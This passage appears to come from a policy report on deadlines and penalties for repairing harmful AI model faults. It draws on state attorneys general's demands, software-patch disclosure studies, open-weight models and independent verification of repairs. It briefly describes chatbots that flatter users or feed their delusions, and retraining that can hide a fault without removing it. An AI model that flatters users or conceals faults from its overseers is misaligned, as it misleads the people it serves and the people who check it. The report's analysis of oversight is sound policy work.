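The fourth row is based on the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The state's attorney general must give a developer 60 days to fix a violation before suing, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues. That would not cover the cost of the repair in the example. The Act also targets AI that a developer deliberately designs for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm, so an accidental fault would probably not count as a violation.

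### What the state attorneys general asked for

On 9 December 2025 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI, about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions. Pennsylvania, New Jersey, West Virginia and Massachusetts led the group (Connecticut Attorney General, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The attorneys general made 16 requests and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026 (Attorneys General, 2025).

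The attorneys general wanted each company to publish how quickly it detects and responds to harmful outputs, and suggested a response within 24 hours for high-risk ones. They also asked for a public log of incidents and changes to training. If a company could not stop dangerous outputs, they wanted it to recall the product using procedures with a record of success, and they pointed to the checklist that the Consumer Product Safety Commission gives makers of household goods.

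The letter sets no date for repair, as distinct from a response. It also defines a "delusional" output as any that is false or likely to mislead. Chatbots make false statements every day, so a company could not treat all of them as incidents, and a usable rule would have to specify which outputs are high-risk. Some kinds of repair can be very quick, though, as OpenAI's one-day rollback of GPT-4o showed.

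The attorneys general made two other requests that could change the developer's calculation without any deadline. They asked companies to tell users directly if they had been exposed to harmful outputs of this kind, which would probably raise the claim rate, and to keep revenue out of decisions about model safety.

The letter had no legal force, although its signatories warned that the companies might already be breaking state law. OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter and shared the concerns, while Microsoft declined to comment, according to The Epoch Times' *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*. On 12 June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including user retention and sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Goddard (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Investigated by State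 Attorneys General*. Moon (2026) also covered the subpoena in *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*.

West Virginia, which had helped lead the letter, was among the eight states that sued OpenAI in October. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the states allege the company sped up its safety tests while marketing ChatGPT as safe. If the states win, a court could order OpenAI to make specific changes by set dates, so these suits may produce a repair deadline sooner than any legislature does.

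### Scholars' proposals and bills

Researchers have mostly worked on getting reports of faults to people who can act on them. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), by Sven Cattell, Avijit Ghosh and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, adapts the system that security researchers use to disclose software flaws, and proposes an independent panel to decide disputes over whether a reported behaviour is a flaw. Such a panel could have overruled GM's classification of its ignition switch.

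*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI, legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith, and a way to send each report to every developer whose model might share the flaw, since a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. Some companies now pay outsiders for reports of certain flaws, but the proposals as a whole have not been adopted. They are meant to make developers aware of defects, and a defect the developer is aware of counts as known for purposes of liability.

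Insurers want the same information. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) recommended that governments require companies to disclose severe AI incidents, as American securities rules do for serious cyberattacks on listed companies. For lesser incidents, they proposed a voluntary, anonymous database modelled on the one NASA runs for pilots. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the proposals would help such companies set prices, but a regulator choosing repair deadlines would need the same data.

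Few legislators have proposed deadlines for repairs. The RISE Act's 30-day deadline is for updating a model's documentation. The other prominent American AI bills of 2025 and 2026 set out what developers must publish, report or pay, and none appears to set a deadline for repairing a harmful model. Under the EU's new liability directive, a maker that fails to supply a safety update can owe compensation, which partly serves the same purpose as a deadline.

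### Evidence that deadlines speed up repairs

The best evidence on deadlines comes from software security, where researchers have long set informal ones. Someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and announces a date on which the details will become public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) used records from the US coordination centre CERT and the website SecurityFocus. It found that makers that had not yet released a patch were nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment once the flaw was public. For a maker with a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day before disclosure, that would cut the expected wait from 100 days to about 40. Makers also responded faster to more severe flaws.

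Since 2014, Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in products from Google and other companies, has given makers 90 days to repair each one. Its published figures for 2019 to 2021 cover 376 flaws.

| Result | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | 351 | 93.4% |
| Maker decided not to repair | 14 | 3.7% |
| Still open when the team published | 11 | 2.9% |

The average repair time fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021. That year, only one flaw went past both the deadline and the 14 extra days that the team sometimes allows. Over the three years, the developers of the Linux operating system averaged 25 days and Oracle averaged 109. These results are consistent with the deadline working, but the team had no comparison group, and many companies were getting faster at releasing updates in those years anyway.

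CISA's deadlines bind only federal agencies, so studies can compare those agencies with other organisations. The security company Bitsight scanned the internet-facing systems of more than a million organisations for a 2024 study. Listed flaws took a median of 174 days to disappear, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Much of that gap may have nothing to do with the list, since organisations would in any case hurry to repair flaws that attackers were using. A better sign of the deadlines' effect is that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet them. Even so, organisations of all kinds missed the deadline for about 60% of listed flaws.

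The agencies had a better record even though, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, CISA's 2021 directive required them to report their progress but set no penalty for lateness. Having to explain a missed date to another part of government may be enough to motivate an official, but it probably wouldn't motivate a company that saves $35 million by missing the date. These results are therefore weak evidence of whether an AI developer would obey a deadline without a penalty. Organisations also seem limited in how fast they can repair flaws. Tenable, which sells security software, cites a Verizon report showing that the share of flaws that organisations fully repaired fell in 2025 from 38% the year before.

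None of these studies concerns harm from a model's ordinary behaviour. Software makers respond to the threat of publication partly because attackers could use a published flaw against their customers. Publishing evidence that a chatbot encourages delusions would instead alert the people it had harmed, and their claims would add to the pressure on the developer. Some faults help criminals, such as a way to get a model to explain how to make a weapon. Publishing these would let criminals use them, as with software flaws, so a private report to a regulator is safer.

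### Rushed repairs

Lawyers at Wiley Rein call CISA's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic", and a hurried repair can fail. Frank Li and Vern Paxson estimated in 2017 that about 7% of security patches in the open-source projects they studied did not fully close the hole and about 5% damaged the software. Maddie Stone of Project Zero found that six of the 24 previously unknown flaws that attackers were caught exploiting in 2020 were closely related to publicly known flaws. More thorough patches might have prevented those attacks.

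In the worked example, the defect does about $1.37 million of harm a day. If the developer tests a repair for 30 days and then releases one that certainly works, victims lose about $41 million in the meantime. If it releases an untested repair today, and the repair fails without anyone noticing, victims lose the full $500 million. As a rough rule, releasing today is therefore better if the chance of failure is below about 8% (41 ÷ 500). If users or regulators would soon notice a failure, releasing early makes sense even at a much higher risk.

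*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Hao Xu, 2008) models how software makers time their patches. In the model, a maker usually releases its patch later than would be best for society, and a longer protected period before disclosure does not always lead to a better patch. A maker that doesn't bear its customers' losses has little reason to spend the extra time on quality.

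A rule can also set separate deadlines for the first response and the full repair. A developer could have a few days to restrict the fault, for example by returning users to an earlier version, and several months to correct it. In the example, waiting 90 days for a full repair costs victims $123 million. An interim restriction that prevented half the harm would save them about $62 million.

### Faults that nobody knows how to repair

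CISA's three-day limit assumes that a patch or another remedy exists, and Wiley Rein's lawyers point out that the directive's guidance does not cover flaws without a patch. AI developers often face such flaws. Nobody has a patch that stops a language model from ever making a false statement, and removing one unwanted behavior without damaging the model's other abilities may take months of research.

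A deadline can still apply, because restricting or withdrawing the product also counts as a repair. CISA's rule works this way, since an agency can always disconnect the machine. The attorneys general wanted a recall where a company could not control the danger. But a rule that compelled the $600 million repair in the worked example would make society worse off. A daily penalty equal to the uncompensated harm would let the developer keep such a product on the market if it paid, whereas a ban would not. Regulators should therefore reserve bans for dangers that money cannot make up for, such as a fault likely to kill people.

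### Small developers

A flat penalty falls hardest on small companies. Suppose another developer has the same defect but a hundredth of the users, so the defect harms 100 people and costs them $5 million in total. Repairing it would cost the developer $10 million. At $100,000 a day, leaving it alone for a year would cost $36.5 million in penalties, so the developer would either make a repair that costs more than the harm or go out of business. A penalty proportional to the number of people exposed, like Taiwan's fine for each scam advertisement, avoids this.

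The EU's Cyber Resilience Act exempts small and very small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour warning deadline. The AI Act caps fines for smaller companies at the lower of two maximums, while large companies face the higher. These concessions can go too far, because a small company can have many users, as Character.AI did. Such a company may also be unable to pay a daily penalty, and a regulator would then need the power to restrict the product directly.

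### Open models

Some developers publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run a copy. Such a developer can release a corrected version and ask hosting sites to delete the faulty one, but it cannot change or delete the copies on other people's computers. It therefore could not meet a deadline for recalling the model.

CISA's approach, which places the duty on the user, fits open models better. A hospital or bank that runs an open model could have a fixed time to install the corrected version or stop using the old one, and regulators can identify such institutions. This would not stop someone who keeps the old version because of its fault, for instance to write scams. The developer can prevent harm from faults of that kind only before release, which is an argument for testing open models more strictly than models a company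 can update remotely.

### Who checks the repair

A deadline gives a developer a reason to declare a fault repaired, so someone else has to check the repair, as NHTSA set out to do with Tesla's Autopilot update. Retraining an AI model can make a fault harder to see without removing it. Hochberg therefore proposes that developers report incidents, repairs and the results of independent checks to an outside body in a standard format.

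Each report would state how long the developer took to find the fault, what it changed, whether the change dealt with the cause, and whether an independent check later confirmed the result. Developers would leave out details that could help a model or an attacker evade the checks. Hochberg wants outsiders involved because companies hold nearly all the evidence, and rigorous testing can delay a launch and reduce revenue. OpenAI paused training after the July break-in, at a cost it called significant, but it did so voluntarily and only after the incident had become public.

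No existing body appears to have both the access and the authority for this work, so the proposal would probably need new legislation. A regulator would need staff who can test models, and NHTSA's small defects office suggests that a government might not hire enough of them. Insurers could do part of the job sooner. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which would give an outsider a record of what went wrong and a reason to ask whether it could happen again.

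One successful check is not enough, because a developer can undo a repair. In October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned in Character.AI's bankruptcy that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on children's use, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A court could make the limits a condition of the sale, and the new owner would then need the court's permission to lift them.
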